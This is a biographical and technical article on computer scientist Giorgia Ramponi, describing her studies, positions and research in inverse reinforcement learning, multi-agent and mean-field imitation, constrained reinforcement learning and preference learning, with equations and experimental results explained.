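# Giorgia Ramponi: career and research in reinforcement learning

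## Studies in Rome and doctorate in Milan, to 2021

Giorgia Ramponi is a computer scientist who studies how machines can learn what to do from human behaviour and feedback when nobody can write down the goal, and how several learning agents affect one another. She has been a tenure-track assistant professor at the University of Zurich since February 2024. Her post covers artificial intelligence for cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical equipment such as robots or cars).

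Ramponi studied computer science at Sapienza University in Rome. According to *Giorgia Ramponi*, a 2021 biography from MIT Rising Stars, she completed her bachelor's degree in 2015 under Gaia Maselli, with whom she also did research on computer networking. She received her master's degree in July 2017, advised by Flavio Chierichetti and Alessandro Panconesi. She then worked on social networks with Marco Brambilla and Stefano Ceri. On her own page, she describes both the networking and social network research as part of a "previous life".

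That work took up the early part of her doctorate at Politecnico di Milano, before she changed subject. In the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Challenges and Opportunities in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), she thanks Brambilla for letting her go once she saw that her interests lay elsewhere, and Marcello Restelli for taking her on. She writes that she started from zero. When she wrote this, she had been working with Restelli for about a year and a half. She completed the doctorate with honours in June 2021.

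### Rewards, policies and games

She moved into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Each action moves the agent from one state to another, usually with some randomness, and the probabilities of these moves are the dynamics of the environment. A reward function defines the task by giving a number to each state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or with what probability. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by γᵗ if it is t steps away, where the discount factor γ is a number such as 0.9, so later rewards count for less. The thesis gives the example of a child on a bicycle who pedals too slowly, falls, and pedals faster next time.

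All of this requires a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an expert, assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal, and infers a reward function that would make it so.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They found that many rewards explain the same behaviour, a difficulty that remains. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy collects zero, so any behaviour counts as optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged.

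Inverse reinforcement learning is a form of imitation learning, which aims to learn a policy from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses recorded data to predict the expert's action in each state, without inferring the expert's goal. The copied policy fits the environment in which the expert acted and may fail in another.

With several agents, the problem becomes a Markov game, a sequential decision problem in which each agent has its own reward function and the next state depends on what all of them do. Each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, so the usual substitute for a single best policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. In matching pennies, a one-state game that Ramponi uses in the thesis, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins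 match and loses a point if they differ. If the first always shows heads and the second always shows tails, the first could go from −1 to +1 by switching, so this is not an equilibrium. Its Nash gap, the most that any one agent could gain by deviating, is 2. When both players choose at random with even odds, the gap is zero.

### The thesis

In her thesis, Ramponi examines what changes when reinforcement learning goes from one agent to many. The environment is no longer stationary because the other agents are learning too, and it becomes unclear whether an agent should maximize its own return, maximize the group's, or seek an equilibrium. Having several agents also creates opportunities, such as observing more than one expert.

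Part one covers background, and the other three parts present new results. Part two is about inverse reinforcement learning with several agents, and contains methods for grouping experts by their goals and for inferring the goal of an agent that is still learning. Part three is about online learning, where mistakes made during learning matter as well as the quality of the final policy. In one of its problems, an outside party with its own reward function can alter the dynamics of the environment. Another is a game in which the learner controls only one player. For this game, Ramponi proves a lower bound on the losses of any method and gives an algorithm that nearly matches it. Part four treats learning in games as optimisation. Ordinary gradient methods can cycle when each player maximises a different objective, so she proposes a variant of Newton's method that converges quickly in two special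 classes of games.

The parts are more closely connected than this list suggests. Many algorithms for games need to know what the other players want, and part two is about finding that out. She ruled one obvious question out of scope, which reward functions would explain a Nash equilibrium, and returned to it only as a professor.

Her reviewers were Lillian Ratliff, whose work on continuous games informs the fourth part of the thesis, and Olivier Pietquin, who later collaborated with her. In 2019 Pietquin had co-developed the only existing method for inferring the goal of an agent that is still learning, and the thesis presents a competing method.

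### Inferring rewards through gradients

That rival first appeared as a conference paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020), which set out to infer an agent's goals from how its behaviour changes as it learns. Standard inverse reinforcement learning has to wait until the agent has become an expert, which may be too late if the agent is an opponent in a game. Experts also reveal little about what to avoid. A driver who has mastered a circuit stays out of trouble, so her laps contain little evidence of how bad trouble is. A driver still learning the circuit gets into many different situations, and how she changes her driving afterwards is evidence about her goals.

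They assume, as most of this literature does, that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "the car has crashed". The observer knows the features and wants to find the weights, w. The learner's policy has adjustable parameters θ, and ψ(θ) lists the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. The expected return is the weighted sum of these totals, so its gradient with respect to θ is Mw, where M is the feature-gradient matrix. M has a row for each policy parameter and a column for each feature, and each entry is the rate at which that feature's total changes with that parameter.

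Now suppose that the learner improves by gradient ascent, with step size αₜ at step t:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ Mₜ w

Write Δₜ for the observed change θₜ₊₁ − θₜ. Then Δₜ = αₜMₜw, and if the observer knows the step sizes and the matrices, the only unknown is w, which enters linearly. This is a regression problem. Minimising the sum of squared errors ‖Δₜ − αₜMₜw‖² over all observed steps, by setting the derivative with respect to w to zero, gives

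ŵ = (Σ αₜ² MₜᵀMₜ)⁻¹ (Σ αₜ MₜᵀΔₜ)

as long as the matrix in the first bracket has an inverse. It has none if, say, some feature never responds to the policy at all.

For example, suppose there is one step of size 0.1, with two parameters, two features and M = diag(2, 1), and the parameters change by (0.10, 0.15). The first bracket is diag(0.04, 0.01) and the second is (0.02, 0.015), so the weights are (0.5, 1.5). The second parameter moved 1.5 times as far as the first although its feature responds half as strongly, so the learner must care about the second feature three times as much as the first.

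An all-zero reward cannot explain this learner, because the gradient would be zero and the parameters would not have changed. Observing the learning process therefore removes the worst of the ambiguity about the reward. That ambiguity remains when one observes only a finished expert, because the gradient vanishes at an optimum and zero reward weights fit perfectly.

The drawback is that the method depends on M, which the observer has to estimate from recorded behaviour. If the observer had estimated the lower right entry as 0.5 instead of 1, the second weight would have come out as 3. Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound on the error in w, part of which shrinks only with more recorded behaviour per learning step, no matter how many steps the observer sees.

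In practice the observer sees neither the parameters nor the step sizes. Their full algorithm, LOGEL, therefore starts with behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the behaviour recorded at each stage of learning. It uses the differences between successive fits as the Δₜ, then alternates between solving for the step sizes and solving for the weights. It cannot recover the overall scale of either, because halving every step size and doubling every weight gives the same predicted changes.

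The first experiments use a small grid world with five regions, which the learner weighted −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the learner's parameters and had enough trajectories to estimate the gradient well, it could recover the weights from a single learning step. With only five trajectories of 20 moves per learning step, it needed several steps. Part of the error was not expected to disappear with more steps, but it did no visible harm.

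LOGEL's derivation assumes that the learner follows the policy gradient, so the team next tested it on four learners, only one of which did. The other three used different update rules (Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration). LOGEL recovered the weights of all four, while the 2019 method failed on the gradient learner and needed more steps than LOGEL on two of the others. In simulated robotics the learner used PPO, a popular algorithm that only loosely resembles plain gradient ascent, and LOGEL was given its learning steps from 10 to 20. Averaged over ten runs, LOGEL found a good reward both for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and for Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, though new agents learnt more slowly from the Reacher reward. The 2019 method found no effective reward for Hopper. The comparison somewhat favoured LOGEL, because the researchers gave it a few hand-picked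 features, which for Hopper (distance moved and effort spent) come close to the real reward, while the 2019 method had to fit a neural network.

An appendix reports a preliminary test at a simulated road junction. The car followed adjustable rules with no meaningful gradient, and LOGEL was applied to ten observed updates.

| Feature | Real weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
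| Jerk | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues call the two columns quite similar, and the recovered weights do have the right order of importance. But a crash is about 590 times as bad as one lost time step under the real weights, and only about 24 times as bad under the recovered weights. A car that optimised the recovered reward might take risks that a car optimising the real one would not.

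So the method tolerates the learners in these tests even though they break its central assumption, but no theorem guarantees that it will. The regression attributes every change in the parameters to the reward. If 0.05 of the 0.15 in the example above had come from a quirk in the learner's update rule, the true second weight would be 1. The estimate of 1.5 would then be 50% too high, and nothing would show the error.

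The same matrix M serves for experts who have finished learning, because their weights must satisfy Mw = 0; requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one rules out the all-zero answer. *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, including Ramponi and Restelli, 2021) applied this idea to data from real people. Ten volunteers drove 5.5 hours on a simulated highway, and the method sorted them into four groups, among them three drivers who kept right and overtook slow cars and five who mostly cared about keeping their speed. From 14 Twitter accounts and the 468,304 posts collected around them, it found three groups, one made up mostly of commercial accounts that repost whatever is popular. The third case used daily records from 1946 to 2010 for the dam on Lake Como, whose operator has to balance preventing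 floods on the shore against supplying water to the farms downstream. Here the researchers let the goals change over time. With five periods, the weight on avoiding floods jumps to 0.94 for 1989 to 2002, after the record flood of 1987, and from 2003, with a run of severe droughts, the largest weight (0.59) goes to drought. This account is appealing, but the team openly acknowledges how much help it needed. Somebody who knew the lake had to judge that five periods made sense, the break falls in 1989 rather than the expected 1988, and the results depend heavily on which features the researchers chose.

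### Rewards for a different environment

Among the highway drivers, a policy cloned from one person often mispredicted another person with the same goals. Researchers commonly give this as the reason for learning rewards, which should carry over where a copied policy does not. Ramponi, Alberto Maria Metelli, Alessandro Concetti and Restelli studied how far that is true in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), to which Metelli and Ramponi contributed equally.

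Earlier methods each had a rule for picking one reward from the many that fit. This paper studies all of them together, as the feasible reward set: all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. The set has an exact description. A reward r is feasible if and only if, for every state s and action a,

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

where s′ is the next state, V is any function of the state, and ζ is a penalty that is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for all others. V turns out to be the value of each state to the expert, and ζ is how much worse the other actions are. Set both to zero and the all-zero reward comes back.

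The formula also shows two sources of error in the reward. The penalty depends on what the expert does, so it is wrong if the observer believes the expert takes an action that the expert avoids. The term E[V(s′)] depends on the dynamics, so errors in the estimated transition probabilities directly cause errors in the reward.

Metelli and colleagues then bound the effect of this error in a new environment with discount factor γ′. If the reward is off by at most c everywhere, the estimated value of acting optimally is off by at most c/(1 − γ′). A policy that is optimal for the wrong reward can lose up to 2/(1 − γ′) times that amount. With γ′ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 can, in the worst case, cause an error of 0.1 in the values and a performance loss of 2, when the maximum possible return from rewards of at most 1 is 10.

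Even with better estimation, a reward that explains an expert's behavior in one environment may recommend the wrong action in another. Suppose an expert always chooses the left of two doors, which leads to the library. She may like the library or she may like left doors, and both rewards are feasible. If the rooms behind the doors are swapped, the two rewards recommend opposite actions. The researchers therefore assume that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one. They consider this unavoidable in their setting, because watching the expert take one action doesn't show how bad the others would have been. The assumption is strong, and the example with the doors violates it. In their own experiments, rewards depend only on the state, which rules out a preference for left doors.

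They also assume that the observer can choose any state and action and receive a random next state, along with the expert's action in the chosen state. This is possible in a good simulator but mostly not in real life, where nobody can put a driver into an arbitrary skid and ask what she would do. They further assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, so one query per state reveals her policy, and that the observer already knows the dynamics of the new environment.

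Under these conditions they prove, to their knowledge, the first sample complexity result for inverse reinforcement learning, a bound on how much data a method needs to reach a given accuracy. With S states, A actions and accuracy ε, sampling every state-action pair equally often takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ′)²(1 − γ)²ε²) samples, leaving out logarithms and the size of the rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same kind of access needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). At γ = γ′ = 0.9, the bound for the inverse problem is ten times as large. They could not say whether the inverse problem really is harder or the bound is just loose.

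Their second algorithm, TRAVEL, concentrates its samples where errors would matter most in the new environment. On a test problem with six states and ten actions, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples of the uniform method, although the uniform method looked better at the very start. In a 3-by-3 grid with an obstacle that blocked the way 80% of the time, behavioural cloning did well as long as the obstacle stayed the same. As the researchers made the obstacle easier to pass, behavioural cloning got worse, but TRAVEL's reward still led to optimal behaviour.

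In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) described the feasible set as the target of many theoretical works on learning rewards through interaction, but noted that no existing algorithm for it could cope with large state spaces. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cast doubt on the assumption about transfer. It proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour and for rewards that may depend on the next state, a reward learnt under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies under any other. Metelli and colleagues had named a possible solution in 2021, observing the expert in several environments, but had not pursued it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach. Its method chooses, within a fixed budget,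 the dynamics under which to observe the expert, so that the inferred reward will hold across a range of them.

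## Postdoctoral research at the ETH AI Center, 2021 to 2023

After her doctorate, Ramponi moved to Zurich and was a postdoctoral researcher at the ETH AI Center from 2021 to 2023. The centre is the hub for AI research at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university for science and engineering. It started with 29 professorships (ETH AI Center guidelines, 2020). By December 2021, it had around 102 professors from all 16 departments, but only 17 doctoral students and 8 postdocs (ETH Foundation, *Researchers looking into AI*, 2021).

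Each postdoctoral fellow at the ETH AI Center has two equal supervisors from different fields. Ramponi's advisers were Andreas Krause, who works on machine learning, and Niao He, who works on optimisation. Google Brain, an AI research group that became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, sponsored her post. She names Olivier Pietquin and Matthieu Geist as the people she worked with at Google.

In 2021, Ramponi was selected for MIT Rising Stars, a programme for women starting academic careers in electrical engineering and computer science. According to her own page, she also designed and taught a course on data science and machine learning for a master's programme that ETH runs with Ashesi University in Ghana.

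### Exploring to find out what the expert wants

The 2021 paper on transferable rewards assumed that the learner could choose any state and action, then see what happened next and what the expert would do. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) dropped that assumption. Its learner starts every episode in the same state and has to reach other states to find out about them. In each state it reaches, it can see which action the expert would choose.

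They illustrate the problem with a crossroads from which four paths lead to different objects. The expert recommends the path to a carrot, either because she prefers the carrot to the treasure at the end of another path or because she wants the treasure but knows that its path is nearly impassable. The learner cannot tell which from her advice and has to try the treasure path to find out how difficult it is.

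The learner aims to approximate the feasible reward set. Every feasible reward must have a near match in the recovered set, and every recovered reward must have a near match in the feasible set. Without the second condition, the learner could succeed by returning every possible reward. Two rewards are a near match if their optimal policies perform almost equally well, so the learner can make a large error about an unreachable state and still succeed.

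An episode lasts H steps. For each state s, action a and step h, the learner keeps an upper bound on its error about the reward:

C(s, a) = (H − h) R · min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n))

where R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of visits so far and ℓ grows only logarithmically with n. A pair that the learner has never visited gets the maximum, and four times as many visits roughly halve the bound. The learner then adds up these uncertainties along the routes it might take:

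E(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ E(s′, a′)

with P̂ the estimated transition probabilities, E on the right taken one step later, and the total capped at (H − h)R. This is the usual equation for the value of acting optimally, with uncertainty in the place of reward. A simple version of the method, AceIRL Greedy, therefore uses ordinary reinforcement learning to go where it can collect the most uncertainty.

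The greedy version has two weaknesses. It looks for places that are uncertain now, without predicting how quickly further visits will settle the matter, and it spends effort on policies that are already out of the running. The full algorithm, AceIRL, corrects both. In each round it

1. predicts how many visits each possible exploration policy would add, and picks the policy that would leave the least uncertainty about policies that may still be optimal;
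2. follows that policy for a fixed number of episodes, recording the transitions and the expert's actions;
3. re-estimates the dynamics, the expert's policy and a reward that fits them;
4. stops if its bound on the remaining error is at most a quarter of the target accuracy ε, and otherwise starts another round.

Lindner and colleagues show that the choice in step 1 is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can solve it without checking every policy.

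They prove that AceIRL needs at most on the order of H⁵R²SA/ε² samples for S states and A actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Uniform sampling with free choice of state has the same bound, so in the worst case, having to reach states by moving through the environment does not increase the order of the bound. A second bound can be much smaller when the expert's best action is clearly better than the next best, because the learner then identifies it sooner.

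The experiments measured how many samples each method needed to find a reasonably good policy, one that lost less than 40% of the difference between the best and worst possible policies. The sample counts are averages over 50 runs, with 50 episodes per round in the first two environments and one episode per round in the others.

| Method | Four Paths | Double Chain | Chain | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
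| Uniform sampling, free choice of state | 1,900 | 1,980 | 78 | 43 |
| TRAVEL, free choice of state | 1,560 | 1,120 | 76 | 35 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 | 161 | 45 |
| AceIRL Greedy | 24,180 | 16,240 | 153 | 46 |
| AceIRL | 10,780 | 11,580 | 142 | 48 |

AceIRL clearly beats random exploration in the two larger problems but makes no real difference in the grid. Because it has to travel through the environment, it needed about seven times as many samples as TRAVEL, the 2021 method, on Four Paths and about ten times as many on Double Chain. The worst-case bound is a poor guide to performance here, since AceIRL Greedy has the same bound but did worse than random exploration on Four Paths. The full method also loses most of its advantage if it updates its plan too rarely. With 200 episodes per round, it needed 16,160 samples on Four Paths, not far below random exploration.

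All of this work concerns small environments with finitely many states and a simulated expert who always answers. Lindner and colleagues left continuous environments to later work. They also left open, as the 2021 paper had, whether inferring a reward is inherently harder than learning from a known one.

### Imitating a crowd

With Pietquin, Geist, He and two others, Ramponi also returned to research on games. Games with many players are hard to analyse because every player reacts to all the others. A mean-field game simplifies this by assuming infinitely many identical players, so that no single player can affect the crowd. Each player then faces a single-agent problem in which the others matter only through their distribution over the states. A driver choosing a route is in roughly this position, since traffic affects her journey but her own car has little effect on traffic.

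Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, asked whether imitating such a crowd is harder than imitating a single expert. The experts are at a Nash equilibrium, and the learner sees their behaviour but not their rewards. Let V(π′, π) be the expected return of one player who follows π′ while everybody else follows π. The paper measures the error of a learnt policy π by its Nash imitation gap:

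max over π′ of V(π′, π) − V(π, π)

This is the Nash gap of the learnt policy once the whole population has adopted it. Earlier methods had mostly measured how well a single imitator would do among experts. That is the wrong test if, say, a navigation app gives the learnt policy to every driver, because the traffic will then change. If the players do not interact, the gap reduces to the ordinary imitation gap, which is how much less return the imitator gets than the expert.

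Suppose that the crowd affects only the rewards, for instance through a penalty for being in a crowded place. Let ε be the imitator's cloning error: the difference between its action probabilities and the expert's, added up over actions and averaged over the states that the experts visit, at the worst time step. Each step moves the imitating population at most ε further from the expert one, so after n steps the two differ by at most nε. Adding this up over H steps gives something of order H²ε, and the bound that Ramponi and colleagues prove is

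H²(r + 2L)ε

where r is the largest reward and L measures how strongly rewards respond to the crowd. Behavioural cloning of a single expert also has an error of order H²ε. The crowd changes the constant and nothing else, because a player's movements still depend only on that player's own policy. Adversarial imitation, which tries to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action, does better, with H in place of H², again as with one agent.

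If the crowd also affects the dynamics, errors feed on themselves. Imitators who stray change how everybody moves, which makes more of them stray. If dₙ is the difference between the two populations after n steps, then

dₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + K)dₙ + ε

where K measures how strongly the dynamics respond to the crowd. The difference can now grow like (1 + K)ⁿ, and the bounds on the Nash imitation gap become exponential in H, both for cloning and for adversarial imitation that keeps the crowd fixed at the experts' behaviour.

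A small game in the paper illustrates this. Everyone starts in a good state worth 0 per step and can fall into a bad state worth −1 per step, which nobody can leave. The experts always choose the action meant to keep them in the good state, but it fails with probability K times the share of the population already in the bad state. If imitators choose the wrong action 1% of the time, about 7% of them are in the bad state after seven steps when K = 0, and 72% when K = 1. Over 50 steps, the average imitator loses 10.5 points when K = 0 and 43.6 when K = 1.

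Ramponi and colleagues plot this loss as the Nash imitation gap, but for K above 0 it does not fit their definition of that gap. A player who deviates and never makes a mistake is still surrounded by imitators, whose behavior makes the good action fail. With K = 1 such a player would lose about 43.4 points, so deviating gains only about 0.2. The simulation shows that small copying errors can cause large losses across a whole population, but it is not evidence that the Nash gap grows exponentially. The theorems don't settle that question either, because they give upper bounds and the paper proves no matching lower bounds.

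Ramponi and colleagues propose comparing the experts' visits with the imitators' visits when the entire population follows the learnt policy. The bound then grows only with H². Part of the improvement comes from using a stricter measure of error, which already includes the runaway drift and is therefore harder to make small. Minimising this error requires choosing one policy for a whole population at once, a problem known as mean-field control, and they left a practical algorithm for later. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), whose authors include Geist and the EPFL researcher Volkan Cevher, lists this as an open point.

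Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, extended the theory to random shocks that hit everybody at once, as in financial markets, and recovered the main 2023 bounds as special cases. Laurière was also an author of the 2023 paper. The 2026 paper also distinguishes how much a single imitator among experts loses, which is at most about H²ε however strongly the crowd affects the dynamics, from whether the result is an equilibrium when everybody imitates. The exponential bound appears only for the second question.

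### Safety in every episode, or only on average

Ramponi also worked on learning under safety constraints in these years, and the work was published in February 2024, the month she started at the University of Zurich. In a constrained problem, the agent maximises its expected return while keeping one or more other totals, such as a safety score, above a threshold. An agent that doesn't know the environment will make mistakes, which theorists measure by regret, the total shortfall over all episodes. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

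Whether that is safe depends on how the violations are added up. Suppose a drone exceeds its safety limit by 1 in every odd episode and stays 1 below it in every even one. The +1s and −1s cancel, so the sum after 1,000 episodes is zero, even though the drone was unsafe in 500 of them. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur, Cevher, Ramponi and He, 2024) instead uses strong regret, which counts each violation in full and each cautious episode as zero. The drone's strong regret after 1,000 episodes is 500, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

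Primal-dual methods, the usual algorithms, do behave like this. They put a weight λ on each constraint and let the policy maximise its return plus λ times the safety score. The weight rises after a violation and falls after a cautious episode. Because it responds with a delay, the policy swings between unsafe and overcautious behaviour. The average over all episodes converges, but the individual policies may never settle. Ramponi had encountered the same cycling in her thesis, with the policy and the weight as two players with opposed objectives.

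Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding two terms to the objective. One rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, and the other pulls the price towards zero. The price update becomes

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ − η(V − c)

where V is the expected safety score, c the threshold, η the step size and τ the strength of the damping; the algorithm also keeps λ between zero and a maximum. With τ = 0 this is the old method. With τ above zero, the policy and the price approach a single solution, up to an error that depends on the step size. It is the solution of a slightly different problem, so τ has to shrink as the planned number of episodes grows. Because the environment is unknown, the algorithm also works with optimistic estimates, which add a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

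The strong regret of this method after K episodes is at most a constant times K^0.93. This bound was the first such guarantee for an efficient primal-dual method, and it resolved a question Efroni and colleagues posed in 2020. Methods based on linear programming had already achieved regret on the order of √K, but they are impractical for large problems.

A rate of K^0.93 grows only slightly more slowly than K. Over a million episodes, the bound on the average violation falls by a factor of less than three, compared with 1,000 for a rate of √K. Halving the bound takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. The guarantee also covers most episodes, but not all. No method could avoid this here, because an agent that knows nothing about an action has to try it to learn that it is dangerous. The proof requires a finite number of states and at least one policy that satisfies every constraint by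 some margin.

In simulation, the method did much better than its bound. The researchers generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, and made the safety score nearly the opposite of the reward so that the two would conflict. The old method kept breaking the constraint throughout, while the new method's oscillations died down. The old method looked better on the ordinary measure, which lets errors cancel. The researchers had tuned the settings for these runs by experiment. With the theorem's settings, the benefit took many more episodes to appear.

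Within eight months, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) reduced strong regret to √K, up to logarithmic factors, in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. This is the best possible rate. The penalty in their method takes only two values: zero if the policy is safe under an optimistic estimate, and otherwise a value so high that breaking the constraint brings no net gain.

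Müller and colleagues had also proved that the final policy becomes nearly optimal and nearly safe, so a user can deploy it alone instead of drawing at random from all the policies produced during training. With a known environment, reaching accuracy ε took on the order of ε⁻¹⁰ updates. In a closely related setting, the method in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) needs on the order of ε^−3.5. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about 3,000 updates instead of ten billion. For unknown environments, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) refined the same analysis to reduce the number of episodes from ε⁻¹⁴ to ε⁻⁶, and extended it to some problems with very many states.

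### Other collaborations

Ramponi also studied constraints in games. With Pragnya Alatur, He and Krause she wrote *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023), on reaching an equilibrium when the players must respect limits. In *Do you pay for Privacy in Online learning?* (2022), Sanyal and Ramponi posed the open problem of whether everything that can be learnt from a stream of examples with a limited number of mistakes can also be learnt under differential privacy, which limits how much the output can reveal about any one example. She also worked with Mutti, De Santi, her doctoral adviser Restelli and others on *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their method lets a user give the learner a partial list of what causes what, such as known links between a patient's measurements. In small tests it learnt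 much faster than a method without such knowledge, and nearly as fast as one with the complete list.

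## Professor in Zurich since 2024: research group, grants and learning from human feedback

Ramponi became tenure-track assistant professor of Artificial Intelligence for Cyber-Physical Systems at the University of Zurich on 1 February 2024, according to the university's announcement, *Prof. Dr. Giorgia Ramponi joins our Department of Informatics*. She is also an affiliated professor at the ETH AI Center and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, according to her own page. She still held the Zurich post in late 2026.

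In 2024 she founded the Autonomous Learning and Predictive Intelligence Lab (ALPI, Italian for "Alps"), which focuses on reinforcement learning theory, imitation learning and multi-agent learning. In 2026 the University of Zurich listed four doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher in the lab. Till Freihaut works on multi-agent imitation learning, and Paul Friedrich on learning in markets and from preferences. Barna Pásztor, whom Ramponi supervises with Andreas Krause, studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a reward estimated from people's judgements. Pásztor writes in his *About Me* that he also led the post-training team for Apertus, an open-source Swiss language model. The fourth student is Lucia Pezzetti. The postdoc, Thomas Kleine Buening, applies reward and preference learning to language models. The department has separate pages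 for a second postdoc, Giuseppe Chindemi, and a research associate, Maël Macuglia.

Two grants support this work. In June 2024 Ramponi won funding from the Hasler Foundation for a "Unified Feedback Integration Framework for Reinforcement Learning", which is meant to handle rewards, demonstrations and preferences together. In 2025 the Swiss National Science Foundation gave her a Starting Grant, its highest level of career funding, for "Multi-agent learning from demonstrations and human feedback". The foundation funded 41 of 425 applications that year, according to the University of Zurich's *SNSF Starting Grant for Giorgia Ramponi*. The project is about agents that learn together when nobody has specified a reward. That December, Ramponi (2025) advertised positions on it in *Hiring PhD and Postdoctoral researcher at University of Zurich*. The University of Zurich also reported that the ETH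 AI Center and a regional marketing organisation included her in their 2025 list of the "Top 100+ Women in AI + Data in Switzerland".

### From comparisons to a reward

Preferences are often the easiest kind of feedback to give. Somebody who could neither fly a drone through a loop nor write a formula for a good one can still say which of two loops looked better. To turn such answers into a reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each behaviour has a score R, the sum of the rewards along the way, and a person prefers A to B with probability

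P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The probability that the person picks A over B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the person picks A about 73% of the time. The learning algorithm receives only the person's answers and searches for the reward function that makes them most probable.

Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, so researchers cannot infer a reward's absolute level from comparisons. They can infer its scale, which they could not do from a perfect expert's behaviour, because doubling the scores to 4 and 2 raises the probability to 88%. This only works if people make mistakes at the rate the formula predicts.

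A learner also gets almost no information from some comparisons. If one behaviour is ahead by 5 points, the person picks it 99.3% of the time, and if it is ahead by 6 points, 99.8% of the time, so the learner would need a great many answers to tell a 5-point lead from a 6-point one. Because people's time is limited, it matters which questions the learner asks.

### Choosing questions without acting

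Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied this choice when the learner is not allowed to act in the real environment. Ramponi was the senior author, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Intensive care is their main example. A hospital has records of past treatment and cannot experiment on patients, but a clinician can say which of two courses of treatment went better.

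An earlier method, OPRL, shows the expert pairs of recorded trajectories (a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode). It draws the pairs at random or picks those whose ranking is most uncertain. Pace and colleagues' method, Sim-OPRL, generates new trajectories instead. It

1. fits several models of the dynamics to the records, and uses their disagreement to measure how uncertain the dynamics are;
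2. fits several reward functions to the answers so far and finds the best policy for each, with a penalty wherever the dynamics models disagree;
3. simulates these policies and shows the expert the two trajectories whose ranking the reward functions dispute most;
4. adds the answer to the data and repeats until the budget of questions runs out.

The final policy maximises the estimated reward minus penalties for uncertainty about both the reward and the dynamics. While collecting the expert's answers, however, Sim-OPRL favours uncertainty about the reward, because the answers can reduce it. It still avoids uncertainty about the dynamics, which the answers can't reduce.

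Pace and colleagues bound the loss of the final policy by two terms. One, ε_T, comes from errors in the dynamics and shrinks only with more or better records. The other comes from errors in the reward and shrinks like 1/√N after N comparisons. Reaching a total loss of ε therefore takes a number of comparisons on the order of

1/(ε − ε_T)²

If the target is a loss of 20 points and errors in the dynamics account for 15 of them instead of 10, the learner needs four times as many comparisons. OPRL has a similar bound, but its reward term is multiplied by a potentially very large factor that depends on how well the recorded trajectories cover what the best policy would do.

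The table shows how many comparisons each method needed in the experiments to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six runs. The method in the last column was allowed to act in the real environment.

| Environment | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | With real access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (five states) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
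| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The star problem shows why Sim-OPRL needs fewer comparisons. Every recorded trajectory passes through the one bad state, so comparing two of them gives little information about how bad that state is. Sim-OPRL can simulate a path that avoids the state and collect feedback on that path.

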